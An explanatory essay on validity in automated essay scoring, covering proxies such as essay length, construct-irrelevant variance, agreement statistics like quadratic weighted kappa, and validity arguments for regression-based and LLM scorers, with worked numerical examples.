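# Construct-relevant and construct-irrelevant factors in automated scoring

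## What an automated scorer does and what a construct is

Automated scoring is the use of computer programs to mark answers that people give in their own words, such as essays, short explanations, or accounts of what they would do in a difficult situation. Testing organisations adopted it mainly to save time and money. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) reports that more than 655,000 people took the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study, in 2012, and that each wrote two essays. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which administers the GRE, has used a scoring program called e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) notes that studies typically find such programs agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with one another. But this agreement doesn't show what the program based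 its marks on. People tend to give high marks to long, correctly spelled essays with unusual words, so a program that measured only those features could match human marks fairly well without detecting whether the essay made sense.

### From an essay to a mark

In spring 2026, sixth-grade students in Texas read an article about Wang Yani, a Chinese painter who had her first exhibition at age four, and wrote an essay on how art had affected her life. The Texas Education Agency's *Grade 6 Reading Language Arts Constructed-Response Scoring Guide* (2026) prints some of the real answers with their scores. In one 104-word answer, the student states that art has changed Yani's life "massivly", lists the countries where she has shown her work, quotes the line of the article that contains the same list, and ends by encouraging the reader to be creative. The student uses the word "experience" three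 times and misspells it each time.

The marks come from a rubric, a written description of what an answer must show to earn each score. Texas scorers give 0 to 3 points for organisation and development of ideas, and 0 to 2 for conventions, which cover sentence construction, punctuation, capitalisation, grammar and spelling. This essay earned 1 point in each category. It has a controlling idea and a conclusion, but the student repeats the evidence and hardly explains it, and the sentences run into one another. Two scorers mark each essay and the state adds their totals, so if both gave this essay 2, its final score would be 4 out of 10.

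A machine has to arrive at that 2 differently. Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer (2020), in *Digital Module 18*, define automated scoring as the use of algorithms to score open-ended answers by mimicking human scoring, and they cover the process from data collection through training to live use. The developer first collects answers that trained people have already marked. Software then turns each answer into numbers, and the developer fits a model that uses those numbers to predict the human mark as closely as possible. To check the model fairly, the developer compares its predictions with human marks on answers that were not used to fit it. The program can then mark new answers, alone or alongside a person.

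An invented formula makes the procedure concrete. Suppose the fitting produced this:

predicted mark = 0.5 + 0.02 × (number of words) − 0.1 × (number of misspelled words)

The Yani essay has 104 words, five of them misspelled, so its predicted mark is 0.5 + 2.08 − 0.5 = 2.08, which rounds to the correct mark of 2. The Texas guide also contains a 135-word answer with three misspelled words. Its predicted mark is 2.9, which rounds to 3, but its actual mark was 0 because the student retold the article without presenting a controlling idea. The formula has no term for a controlling idea, and changing the weights for words and misspellings would not add one.

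### Four designs

Real scorers of the oldest type work like that formula, with more terms. Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in 1964, and *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) describes its first trial. At least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by high-school students. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 features of each, such as the number of commas and the average word length. Multiple regression then found the weights with which these measurements best predicted the teachers' ratings. In a further test, Page set the weights using half of a set of essays and had the program score 138 others. He printed the correlations among four teachers and the program with the names removed, under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" The correlations ranged from 0.44 to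 0.61, and the program did not stand out.

This design combines hand-built features with regression. E-rater uses it too, though its second version has a smaller set of features that its developers tied to recognised aspects of writing. In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett objected that developers often combined features by running a separate regression for each essay question. The weights, and even the features, could then change between questions without any basis in a theory of good writing.

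A fine-tuned language model scores essays without the hand-made list. A language model is a neural network that developers have trained on large amounts of text. It represents a passage as long strings of numbers, which have no labels such as "commas". To fine-tune the model, developers run essays that people have marked through it and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network) until its output is close to those marks. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) lists versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3 among the models that researchers have adapted to essay scoring in this way. Such a scorer can respond to word order and content, which Page's counts mostly could not. However, nobody can tell directly from the model which properties of an essay affected the mark.

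Developers can also leave the parameters of a large language model (LLM) unchanged and give it written instructions, which is called prompting. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested this approach on Estonian ninth-grade exam essays. The model received the context, the task, the rubric and the essay, much as a human grader would. Each essay was submitted nine times, with each request covering only one rubric category, and the model was instructed to give an explanation before the grade. Prompting does not use human ratings to set weights, but developers may include a few marked essays in the prompt as examples, and they still need human ratings to check the results.

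In the remaining design, an LLM extracts features and a regression weights them. Walsh, Ivan and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to identify features of personal and professional skills*, studied the extraction step using a situational judgement test, in which people explain how they would handle a described situation. In one scenario, a manager named Gary looks at his phone instead of working and takes credit for his staff's efforts. The researchers gave the LLM the scenario, the questions, the answer and a description of one feature, such as whether the writer considers the perspectives of the different people involved. The LLM had to choose one of the levels defined for that feature and give its reasoning. The perspectives feature had three levels, and four of the seven features were true or false. Even if a feature has a suitable name, the LLM's output for it can bring the wrong content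 into the regression. In this study, the output did not always match what human raters understand a feature to mean. Two human coders found that 5 to 6% of answers were insensitive to someone's legitimate concerns, while o4-mini, an OpenAI model of 2025, put that label on 22.2%.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, describe a full scorer of this kind, trained on 26,571 human-rated answers from 910 students. One can inspect the weights on the features, as in Page's program, but not how the LLM reaches its decision about each feature.

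### Trins, proxes and constructs

Page used two terms to distinguish what his program counted from what the teachers cared about. A "trin" is a variable of intrinsic interest to the human judge, and his example is diction, or "aptness of word choice". A "prox" is a variable that the computer measures as an approximation or correlate of a trin. His prox for diction was the proportion of uncommon words, which the program could find by checking each word against a stored list of common ones. In his data, essays with more words from the common list tended to receive lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.48. But a student who replaced "big" with "elephantine" throughout an essay would raise the prox and probably make the diction worse.

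The current term is proxy, meaning a measurable feature that correlates with the skill in the data but is not the skill, and that can change without it. Length is the most familiar example. In its report on a trial of Page's later software with essays from a teacher licensing examination, Education Week (1995) mentioned research showing that raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. Page defended the proxes on practical grounds, telling the newspaper that they "do a good job". He had also simplified his task in the 1960s by treating the teachers' overall judgements as the trins, so that a program could succeed by predicting those judgements, whatever had influenced the teachers.

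Whether a proxy matters depends on what the test is for. A construct is the skill or quality a test is intended to measure, as defined by the test's developer. A construct-relevant factor is a feature of a response that falls within that definition, and only such features should affect the score. All other features are construct-irrelevant factors. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick named two ways scores can go wrong and thought both occurred in every assessment.

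Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by construct-irrelevant factors. Messick divided it into two kinds. In the first, some people score too low because the task contains an extraneous obstacle, such as needlessly hard reading in a test of science knowledge. In the second, some people score too high because something extraneous helps them, such as already knowing a reading passage well. An automated scorer can add either kind after the student has finished writing. For example, it can score a good writer too low by deducting marks for an unusual but correct word, or score a padded answer too high by adding marks for length alone.

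Construct underrepresentation occurs when a score fails to reflect some part of the defined skill. Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order. If the words inside each sentence of the Yani essay were shuffled, its length, spelling errors and average word length would stay the same, but the argument would be lost. A score can also fail to reflect the accuracy of the content. Another Texas student wrote that Yani had made over 4,000 paintings by the age of four, but the article gives the age as six. Zhang judged in 2013 that the scorers of the time were poorly equipped to check whether a claim was correct, or to assess argument and creativity. An LLM with the article in its prompt at least has the text needed to check the age, so this gap depends on the scorer's design. Underrepresentation often occurs together with reliance on construct-irrelevant factors, because a scorer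 that gives no weight to explanation has to predict the human marks from something else.

### The same misspelling in two tests

Whether a factor is relevant depends on the test. The Texas rubric lists spelling, so "experince" can properly lower a student's score there. Walsh and Ivan's scorer marks a situational judgement test of personal and professional skills. One of its questions concerns Alex and Kendra, two friends who lead a group project together. Kendra is pushing a strict schedule, Alex wants the group to have more say, and the student has to explain how the pair could have worked with the group on a realistic plan. A good answer might propose a rough timeline and a short meeting to adjust it. Misspelling "timeline" doesn't make that proposal less collaborative, so the developers classed spelling, grammar and organisation as construct-irrelevant. Walsh and colleagues had already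 noted that the features used to score writing tests have no direct link to most of what a judgement test measures, so a developer cannot simply reuse a writing scorer. Errors still matter if they make an answer unreadable, because nobody can then tell whether it shows collaboration.

The same feature can also be relevant to one score on a test and irrelevant to another. In Texas, spelling counts towards the conventions score but not the score for organisation and development. If a machine lowered both scores because of "experince", only the conventions deduction would be justified, and the total of 2 would not reveal the error. The rubric also links the two scores, because an essay with 0 for organisation and development automatically gets 0 for conventions, however well the student spells.

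Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas. One might treat this skill as irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had included it in a broader construct, "mathematical power". Response length is a similar case in Texas. The rubric awards no points for length, but a student can hardly develop an idea in detail without using more words. The developer has to decide such cases and give reasons, as part of the chain of claims that links a response to a score and its use.

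### Correlation, weighted kappa and Cohen's d

Three statistics recur in the evidence about scorers. Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Page found a correlation of 0.32 between essay length and the teachers' ratings, so longer essays tended to get higher ratings, with many exceptions.

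Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the most widely used measure in essay scoring, according to *Beyond Score Prediction*. Like correlation, it runs from −1 to 1, but it also takes account of a constant difference in severity, which correlation ignores. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of 890 results from LLMs that scored short answers, gives two properties that distinguish QWK: it penalises larger discrepancies more heavily, and it corrects for agreement by chance. QWK equals 1 minus the average squared difference between the two marks for each essay, divided by the average squared difference that would result from pairing the two sets of marks at random. Squaring makes a gap of two marks weigh four times as much as a gap of one.

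Suppose a teacher gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two machines mark the same essays:

| | Marks for the four essays | Exact matches | *r* | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Machine B | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Machine A always gives one mark too many. Its correlation is perfect. Its average squared difference is 1, and random pairing would produce an average of 3.5, so its QWK is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. Machine B gives the right mark three times and is two marks off once. Its average squared difference is also 1, but its marks are less spread out, so random pairing would produce an average of only 2, and its QWK is 1 − 1/2, or 0.50.

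In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), a single prompted LLM scoring real essays reached a QWK of 0.57 with no marked examples and 0.72 with a few. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) trained an LLM on essays for two questions from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and used it to score 12,100 essays on eight questions that were new to it. QWK ranged from 0.68 to 0.73. On the question with the lowest QWK, the model put 77% of all essays in the correct one of three bands, but only 54% of those that belonged in the low band. A single coefficient can hide a weakness of that size. The two studies also used different essays and scales, so their QWK values don't show which design is better.

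A high value also does not explain why the scorer and the raters agree. Attali and Burstein cited a common finding that a scorer that considers only essay length can agree with raters almost as well as another rater does, and added that such a system is clearly not valid. A researcher can test whether length or spelling affects the marks by changing that feature, scoring the answers again and comparing the averages.

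Cohen's *d* expresses the resulting difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose a scorer gives a set of essays an average of 2.4 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the average rises to 2.7 after someone corrects all the spelling. Then *d* is 0.3 divided by 1.2, or 0.25. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Whether 0.25 is a fault depends on the construct. It might be appropriate for the Texas conventions score, but it would need an explanation in the test about Alex and Kendra.

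The interpretation of a published *d* depends on how it was calculated and how many answers it is based on. When the same answers are scored before and after a change, some researchers divide the average change in score by the spread of the individual changes instead of the spread of the scores, which can make the same shift look much larger. Walsh and Ivan found by simulation that they needed at least 500 answers to obtain a 95% confidence interval for *d* narrower than 0.2, and they used 545.

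## The validity argument behind a machine score

Kappa, correlation and Cohen's *d* describe how a program marked a particular set of answers. Whether the marks are valid depends on what people conclude from them. Isaac Bejar of ETS gives an example in a chapter of Ercikan and Pellegrino's *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (2017). The GRE used e-rater's mark only to check a human rater's mark, and a second person read the essay if the two marks differed by more than a set amount. If e-rater overrated a padded essay, a person would probably notice. If a college used the same program as its only rater, the same error would directly affect the student's score. The college would therefore need much stronger evidence of validity, even though the program and its marks would be identical in both cases.

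Messick held that validity is a property of the meaning of scores, not of a test. A score depends on the tasks, the people who respond and the setting, so evidence from one population may not hold for another. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1990) added that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can strengthen or weaken it. The claim "E-rater is valid" is therefore incomplete unless it names the students, the task, the skill and the decision to be based on the marks. Messick's two threats to validity, construct-irrelevant variance and construct underrepresentation, are general ways such a claim can be wrong, and each supplies a rival explanation of the marks that the developer has to rule out.

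### Kane's method and the Standards

Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, turned this view into a procedure, which he set out at length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Kane and Mislevy describe it in three steps. The developer writes down the proposed interpretation and use as explicit claims, reviews the existing evidence to find those that look most doubtful, and tests those hardest. They quote the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who held that the job of validating an interpretation was "to find out what might be wrong with it". An interpretation that survives all reasonable challenges is acceptable for the time being.

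In *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, Burstein and LaFlair (2024) summarise the claims Kane considered the minimum for a standardised test: that the scoring is appropriate and unbiased, that a person would get about the same score on another occasion or another form of the test, and that the score indicates how the person would perform outside the test. Carol Chapelle and colleagues added three more when they applied the method to TOEFL in 2008. The tasks must call on abilities that matter in the setting of interest, the relevant construct must explain the performance, and the scores must be useful for the decisions people base on them. The claims build on one another, so evidence for the later ones cannot make up for a biased scorer.

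American testing organisations work from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional bodies publish jointly. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. It names five types of evidence: the content of the test, the processes people use to respond, the internal structure of the test, the relations between its scores and other variables, and the consequences of testing. These types don't form an argument on their own, so a developer still has to say which claim each study supports. The edition predates LLM scoring and mentions automated scoring in only three places.

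The 2014 *Standards* are being revised but apply until the new edition appears. AERA announced the revision committee in June 2024 in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report that respondents asked for coverage of AI and automation. According to NCME's *President's Message* of June 2026, a draft was expected to be ready for public comment in early autumn.

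### One essay test, link by link

Suppose a college gives new students 40 minutes to argue for or against a ban on cars in the town centre. The college defines the construct as the ability to develop and support an argument in clear English. A program marks the essays from 1 to 6, and anyone who gets a 3 or less must take an extra writing course. The college doesn't know that the program gives a lot of weight to length. Ana answers the main objection to her view in 220 words and gets a 3. Ben makes one point four times in 520 words and gets a 5.

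The step from essay to mark requires the program to give each essay the mark a careful reader would give it under the rubric. To support this claim, the college needs a rubric that fits its definition, evidence that trained raters applied the rubric consistently, and a comparison of human and machine marks on new essays. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) adds an expert review of essays at every score level and a check on how the program handles answers that are off topic or copied from the question. Experts who follow the rubric would put Ana above Ben. If the program reverses a few such pairs, that is ordinary error. But if it regularly overrates long essays and underrates short ones, the claim is false, even if most marks match because longer essays are usually better.

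The college treats Ana's mark on the car question as an estimate of the average she would get on many similar questions. It can test this by having students write two essays and correlating the marks. A scorer that relies on a proxy such as length can pass this test easily, because people who write at length on one topic tend to do so on the next. Suppose the marks vary for three unrelated reasons. Skill in arguing contributes 1.0 to their variance (the square of the standard deviation), the habit of writing at length contributes 0.5, and chance contributes 0.5. Skill and habit carry over to the second essay and chance does not, so the two marks correlate at 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. Without the effect of length, the correlation would be 1.0/1.5, or 0.67.

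Relying on length has made the marks more consistent but a worse measure of skill. Their correlation with skill is the square root of 1.0/2.0, or 0.71, and without the effect of length it would be the square root of 1.0/1.5, or 0.82. Messick allowed for this when he described construct-irrelevant variance as "excess reliable variance". A proxy refutes this second link only if it changes with the task. For example, if students have far more to write about cars than about property tax, their marks will depend on which question they get.

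The third claim is that students' expected marks differ because their skill in arguing differs. To support it, the college has to compare this explanation with rival ones. The marks should correlate well with other measures of argument, such as teachers' ratings of a debate, and less well with typing speed. Messick called these convergent and discriminant evidence. The marks should also rise when a writer answers an objection, but not when she merely repeats a paragraph. A proxy undermines this claim more directly than the others. If repeating a paragraph raises the mark, length explains at least part of the difference between Ana and Ben. Kane and Mislevy caution that nobody has a complete model of what people do when they use a skill as broad as literacy. The evidence therefore has to build up gradually, from particular tasks and rival explanations.

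The college then infers from students' skill how well they will do in coursework, where they have days instead of minutes and can consult sources. To support this inference, it has to show that students with higher marks later write better-argued papers, for example by having experts judge those papers without knowing the marks. Course grades are easier to obtain, but they can mislead. If lecturers also favour long papers, a program that rewards length will predict their grades quite well. Messick accepted that hard reading in a knowledge test does no harm if the test only has to predict performance that requires both reading and knowledge. It still distorts the score as a measure of knowledge. Similarly, Ben's 5 might predict his grades without being evidence that he can argue. The prediction would fail in a course that limits every paper to 500 words.

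The last step is the decision to send everyone with a 3 or less to the extra course. Accurately predicting poor coursework would not be enough to justify it. Shepard argued in *Evaluating Test Validity* that school readiness scores must do more than correlate with later achievement, because the placement has to help the children who receive it. The college could check whether its course helps by comparing students just below the cut-off, who took it, with students just above, who did not. If length determines which side people fall on, Ana spends a term on lessons she doesn't need and Ben misses lessons he does need. Messick considered such harm a measurement problem, but he considered the harm that follows when a sound test shows that some students are behind a question of social policy.

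Cizek disputes that this last step concerns validity. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, he argues that the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. On his view, a useless writing course would be a reason to stop the placement but would not show that the marks mean something else. This theoretical disagreement makes little difference to the problem of proxies. A proxy changes what the mark means, so the college would have to address it under either view.

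### Scoring as one part of the assessment

Some faults in this argument come from decisions made before the scoring program runs. In *Validity and Automated Scoring: It's Not Only the Scoring* (1998), Randy Bennett and Isaac Bejar treated the program as one component of an assessment and described how it interacts with the others, such as the definition of the construct, the tasks, the screen on which people answer and the score report. Changing one component can make another unsuitable.

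Bejar's later chapter explains why this advice is hard to follow. A scoring program is expensive to develop, so its owner wants to use it for many tests, but the features that suited the original test may miss part of what the next one measures. Suppose the college's program cannot detect whether a writer has answered an objection. The college could add a suitable feature or have people mark that part of the essay. It could also rewrite the question so that it no longer calls for objections, which Bejar regards as an unfortunate compromise. Rewriting the question would probably improve the agreement between human and machine marks, but it would do so by measuring less of the skill, since the raters would no longer judge something the program cannot detect.

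Bejar also distinguishes a quality defect, which is a temporary malfunction, from a design defect, which remains until someone redesigns the scorer. A scorer that doesn't measure argument has a design defect, so monitoring it more closely during live scoring won't fix the problem.

In 2012, David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and F. Jay Breyer built on Chapelle's version of the argument in a framework for automated scoring. The framework has five areas of evidence and sets numerical limits for some of the statistics. The table follows Burstein and LaFlair's account of the areas and shows where each fits in the placement example.

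| Area | Example of the evidence | Link in the placement test |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Fit between the scorer, the construct and the rubric | Expected mark to skill |
| Evaluation | Agreement between human and machine marks | Essay to mark |
| Extrapolation | Relation of machine marks to independent measures | Skill to coursework |
| Generalisation | Consistency of marks across alternative tasks | Mark to expected mark |
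| Utilisation | Information for score users about strengths and limitations | Coursework to placement |

The program that overrates Ben could do well in three of these areas. Its marks would agree fairly well with human marks, be consistent across tasks, and predict grades if lecturers like long papers. A developer who collected only those statistics might never discover the problem. They would be most likely to find it under explanation, where someone compares what the scorer measures with the construct. An expert can start that comparison with the list of features and weights for a program like e-rater, but an LLM that follows a written prompt has no such list.

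### What opaque and changeable models require

Casabianca and colleagues at ETS rank scoring methods by how much of the process a developer can see. Among automated methods, those that use hand-built features tied to the construct are the most transparent. Methods that use general counts of words and phrases come next, then models that predict human ratings from an LLM's internal numbers, and finally prompted LLMs. All except prompted LLMs learn to predict human ratings, so the case for their scores depends partly on the quality of those ratings. A prompted LLM's scores lack this support unless the model has been fine-tuned on rated essays.

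The paper requires the same evidence for LLM scorers as for older ones, and adds to it. The developer should record why it chose a particular LLM, how it worded the prompt and what happened when it tried other wordings, because small changes can alter the marks considerably. If it fine-tuned the model, it should show that the training examples represent the people who take the test. A model trained only on essays by Spanish speakers, for example, may misjudge those by other learners of English. The paper also suggests asking the LLM for its reasoning and having experts compare this with the rubric.

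The last suggestion provides weaker evidence than it may seem to, because the reasoning is more text from the same model. An LLM could raise Ben's mark because his essay is long and then describe the essay as "well developed", which an expert might accept. Only rescoring the essay at a different length would reveal the effect. The paper similarly notes that saliency maps, which highlight the words that most influenced a model's output, are not always useful and need evaluation themselves.

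The other additions concern changes in the scorer. A regression gives the same mark every time it receives the same measurements, but an LLM may not. With the temperature, which controls how much an LLM's output varies, set to zero, a fine-tuned version of Llama gave the same scores each time, but GPT-4 did not. Companies that offer LLMs online also retire old versions on their own schedule, so a testing programme can lose the model for which it collected its evidence. The paper recommends scoring one fixed set of answers in every scoring period. Because the answers stay the same, any shift in their marks must come from the scorer, whereas a shift in new students' marks could also come from the students.

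This affects more than the first link. If Ana would get a 3 in May and a 4 in September for the same essay, her mark depends partly on when the college ran the program, so the college can no longer treat it as a stable estimate of her average. The developer has to decide in advance how much variation is acceptable, and should check that scores don't vary more for some groups of students than for others.

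To show how to assemble such evidence, Casabianca and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers from the GRE, TOEFL and Praxis Core, a test for future teachers. They gave it the question, the rubric and the answer, but no marked examples. GPT-4's QWK with human ratings was 0.76 on the GRE, 0.67 on Praxis and 0.55 on TOEFL, compared with 0.88, 0.84 and 0.60 for e-rater. ETS owns e-rater, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these numbers are a poor guide to what current LLMs can do. The gaps that the team found in their own evidence, which QWK values alone would not have revealed, are more useful. They had not repeated the scoring at different times or analysed how the model treated unusual answers. They had no other test scores for comparison, and too few answers to compare groups of test takers. Experts who reviewed GPT-4's reasons for its marks judged them accurate for 65% of the answers reviewed. Casabianca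 and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak for GPT-4 to score these high-stakes tests without e-rater or human raters.

Such studies take time and expert labour, and the paper warns that an off-the-shelf LLM may save less money than its buyers expect.

### Can a classroom scorer do without explicit construct validity?

In *Trustworthy Automated Essay Scoring without Explicit Construct Validity* (2018), West-Smith, Butler and Mayfield argued that some scorers don't need this kind of case. They observed that developers had usually defended their scorers with hand-built features and methods from large-scale testing. In their view, this defence doesn't suit newer machine learning, which has no hand-built features, or classroom use, where students get feedback while they are still learning. They proposed a different framework for such scorers and applied it to Revision Assistant,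 a classroom product from Turnitin.

There are good reasons for this position. A wrong mark on a draft harms a student much less than a wrong mark on an admissions test, and a teacher familiar with the student can overrule the draft mark. Burstein and LaFlair also accept that high-stakes tests need more and better evidence than others. A list of well-named features does not guarantee validity either, since a feature called "development" may only count words.

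But a classroom scorer also supports a decision about what the student should change next. If Ben adds a fifth repetition to his essay and his mark goes up, he learns something false about writing and may act on it in every later draft. A teacher can correct this only by noticing it, and many schools adopt such programs so that teachers don't have to read every draft. Messick applied the principles of validity to all assessments, including portfolios of students' work. A developer needs less evidence when the stakes are lower, but still needs some reason to think that the mark reflects the skill.

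High agreement with human raters is not enough reason to think that a machine score measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose a teacher judges 100 drafts and finds 50 well argued, of which 45 are long and 5 are short. Of the 50 poorly argued drafts, 45 are short and 5 are long. A program that approves every long draft and rejects every short one agrees with the teacher on 90 drafts. So does a program that judges the argument and makes ten random mistakes. Now suppose students discover that longer drafts do better, and the students who wrote the 45 short, poorly argued drafts pad them. The first program approves all of these, and its agreement falls to 45 out of 100. The second still agrees with the teacher on about 90. Agreement on the original drafts could not distinguish the two programs, and a larger sample of the same kind of drafts would not have helped.

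Casabianca and colleagues found high agreement between GPT-4 and a human rater in their small TOEFL sample. On the 123 answers with two human ratings, GPT-4's marks correlated with the second rater's at 0.79, while the two raters' marks correlated at 0.70. They pointed out that this does not show that the reasons for the agreement are appropriate, and that people would still have to evaluate the scores. On Praxis, the same model with the same prompting method correlated with the second rater at only 0.53, although the two raters correlated at 0.94, so strong agreement on one test does not guarantee strong agreement on another.

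West-Smith, Butler and Mayfield are right that a scorer can be trustworthy without a list of named features. Messick wrote that validity does not require any one form of evidence, provided that other evidence supports the intended meaning of the score and counts against other interpretations. For a classroom program, the developer might show that a draft's mark rises when the student adds a reason or answers an objection, and stays the same when the student repeats a paragraph. The developer can do this without access to the inside of the model, but must state what counts as better writing, because otherwise nobody could say which changes ought to raise the mark.

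## How human ratings bring proxies into a scorer

Developers fit most scorers to human ratings. A scorer fitted this way would reward length even if every rater judged the skill perfectly and ignored length. Raters may well favour long essays, which is another possible reason a scorer rewards length.

### Why length gets a weight even from unbiased raters

Suppose a test measures skill in arguing, and skill and essay length are each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Skilled writers tend to write more, so the two correlate at 0.4. The raters are ideal, so each rating equals the writer's skill. The program measures essay length exactly but can't observe skill directly. Its other features give an estimate of skill that equals the true value plus random error with a variance of 1.

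Regression finds the weights *a* and *b* for which *a* × reading + *b* × length comes closest to the ratings. At the best weights, the remaining errors don't correlate with the reading or with length, because otherwise a change in one of the weights would reduce them further. This condition gives two equations, built from variances and covariances (a covariance is a correlation before anyone rescales it to run from −1 to 1). The reading has a variance of 2, half from skill and half from error. Its covariance is 0.4 with length and 1 with the ratings, and length has a covariance of 0.4 with the ratings:

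2*a* + 0.4*b* = 1

0.4*a* + *b* = 0.4

The second equation gives *b* = 0.4 − 0.4*a*. Putting this into the first gives 1.84*a* = 0.84, so *a* is 0.46 and *b* is 0.4/1.84, or 0.22.

Length gets this weight because the reading is imperfect. If two essays get the same reading but one is much longer, the longer one probably comes from the better writer, since better writers usually write more. Including length raises the correlation between the program's marks and the ratings from 0.71 to 0.74, so a developer who wants high agreement will keep it.

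The weight on length shrinks as the program measures argument more accurately. With an error variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the weight would be 0.09, and with no error it would be zero. With an error variance of 4, it would be 0.33, so a program that detects argument poorly relies more on length.

If the raters do favour long essays and add 0.3 to the mark for each standard deviation of length, the right-hand sides of the equations become 1.12 and 0.7. The weight on the reading stays at 0.46, and the weight on length rises by exactly 0.3, from 0.22 to 0.52. Better features could reduce the original 0.22 but not the additional 0.3, because the raters' preference for length is part of the marks the program has to predict.

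| | Length left out, unbiased raters | Length included, unbiased raters | Length included, biased raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on length | 0 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with the ratings | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Correlation with skill | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Rise in the mark after padding by two standard deviations | 0 | 0.43 | 1.03 |

The last row describes a student who pads an essay by two standard deviations of length without improving the argument. An ideal rater would give the same mark, but the program fitted to ideal ratings adds 0.43. The program fitted to biased ratings adds 1.03, although the biased raters would have added only 0.6. The program adds more than they would because its weight on length reflects both their preference for longer essays and the correlation between length and skill.

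The bias also makes the program look better. Its correlation with the ratings rises from 0.74 to 0.81, while its correlation with skill falls to 0.71, the same as if the developer had left length out. A developer who saw only the correlations with the ratings would choose the program that measures skill less well.

The weight of 0.22 holds as a prediction about essays in general, as long as students write the way they did when the developer collected the data. But it makes the scorer overrate anyone who pads their essay and underrate a concise writer like Ana.

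Fine-tuning a language model creates the same pressure, because it favours any property of the text that helps predict the ratings. The ratings have less influence on a prompted LLM, but they can still bring in a proxy if the prompt includes marked examples, or if the developer tries several prompts and keeps the one whose scores best match the raters' scores.

### How closely ratings follow length

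In March 2005, the College Board added a 25-minute essay to the SAT, its American college admission test. Two trained readers marked each essay, for a total score from 2 to 12. Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked at a small number of essays that the College Board used to train its readers. He told a reporter that someone who graded the essays by length without reading them would "be right over 90 percent of the time".

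Kobrin, Deng and Shaw of the College Board tested the criticism in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, using 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. The number of words correlated with the score at 0.62, so it explained 39% of the variance in scores. That is a strong relation, though far weaker than Perelman's remark suggests. It is also typical. Powers (2005), in *Wordiness*, reviewed earlier research on length and quality, and most of the studies he covered found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70, according to Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*

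In the SAT study, readers may have been biased toward essays that merely looked long. Essays that reached the second page averaged 7.4, and those that did not averaged 5.3. After Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for the number of words, the averages were still 7.2 and 6.5. Large handwriting can carry an essay onto the second page without improving its argument. The evidence is weak, however, because temporary staff counted the words by hand. When two of them counted the same essay, their totals differed by more than two words in 23% of cases, so part of the remaining gap may reflect words that the staff missed.

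The correlation between essay length and human scores also varies widely between sets of essays. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, calculated it for three public collections. It was 0.71 for essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, which raters had given a single overall mark. It was 0.37 and 0.18 for two collections by learners of English, which raters had marked on several separate traits. Five of the six traits in the collection with the lowest correlation concerned language, such as grammar and vocabulary. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a similar contrast within one study of primary-school writing, where length correlated at 0.62 with ratings of meaning and purpose but at only 0.09 with ratings of grammar and spelling.

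These differences are equally consistent with ideas taking words to develop, which correct spelling does not, and with raters falling back on length when a quality is hard to judge. In the American essays, an LLM's marks followed length less closely than the human marks did, and Kucia and colleagues attributed the gap to a human tendency to confuse length with quality. But the gap could also arise if the LLM's marks failed to reflect some of the development that raters noticed in longer essays.

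Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, attributes the link between length and score to the short timed essay. In data he combined from the College Board and other sources, including his own tests at MIT, length accounted for 40 to 60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. In a study he cites of untimed psychology essays, length accounted for only 1.7% of the variance in grades. He thinks students who have to write immediately on an unfamiliar question gain by writing as many words as possible, regardless of content.

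His comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the tests also differed in their students, questions and raters. The psychology essays had a limit of 1,250 words. If most students wrote close to that limit, length would hardly vary, which would weaken its correlation with scores. Writing many words in 25 minutes may also demonstrate fluency, which some researchers consider part of writing skill.

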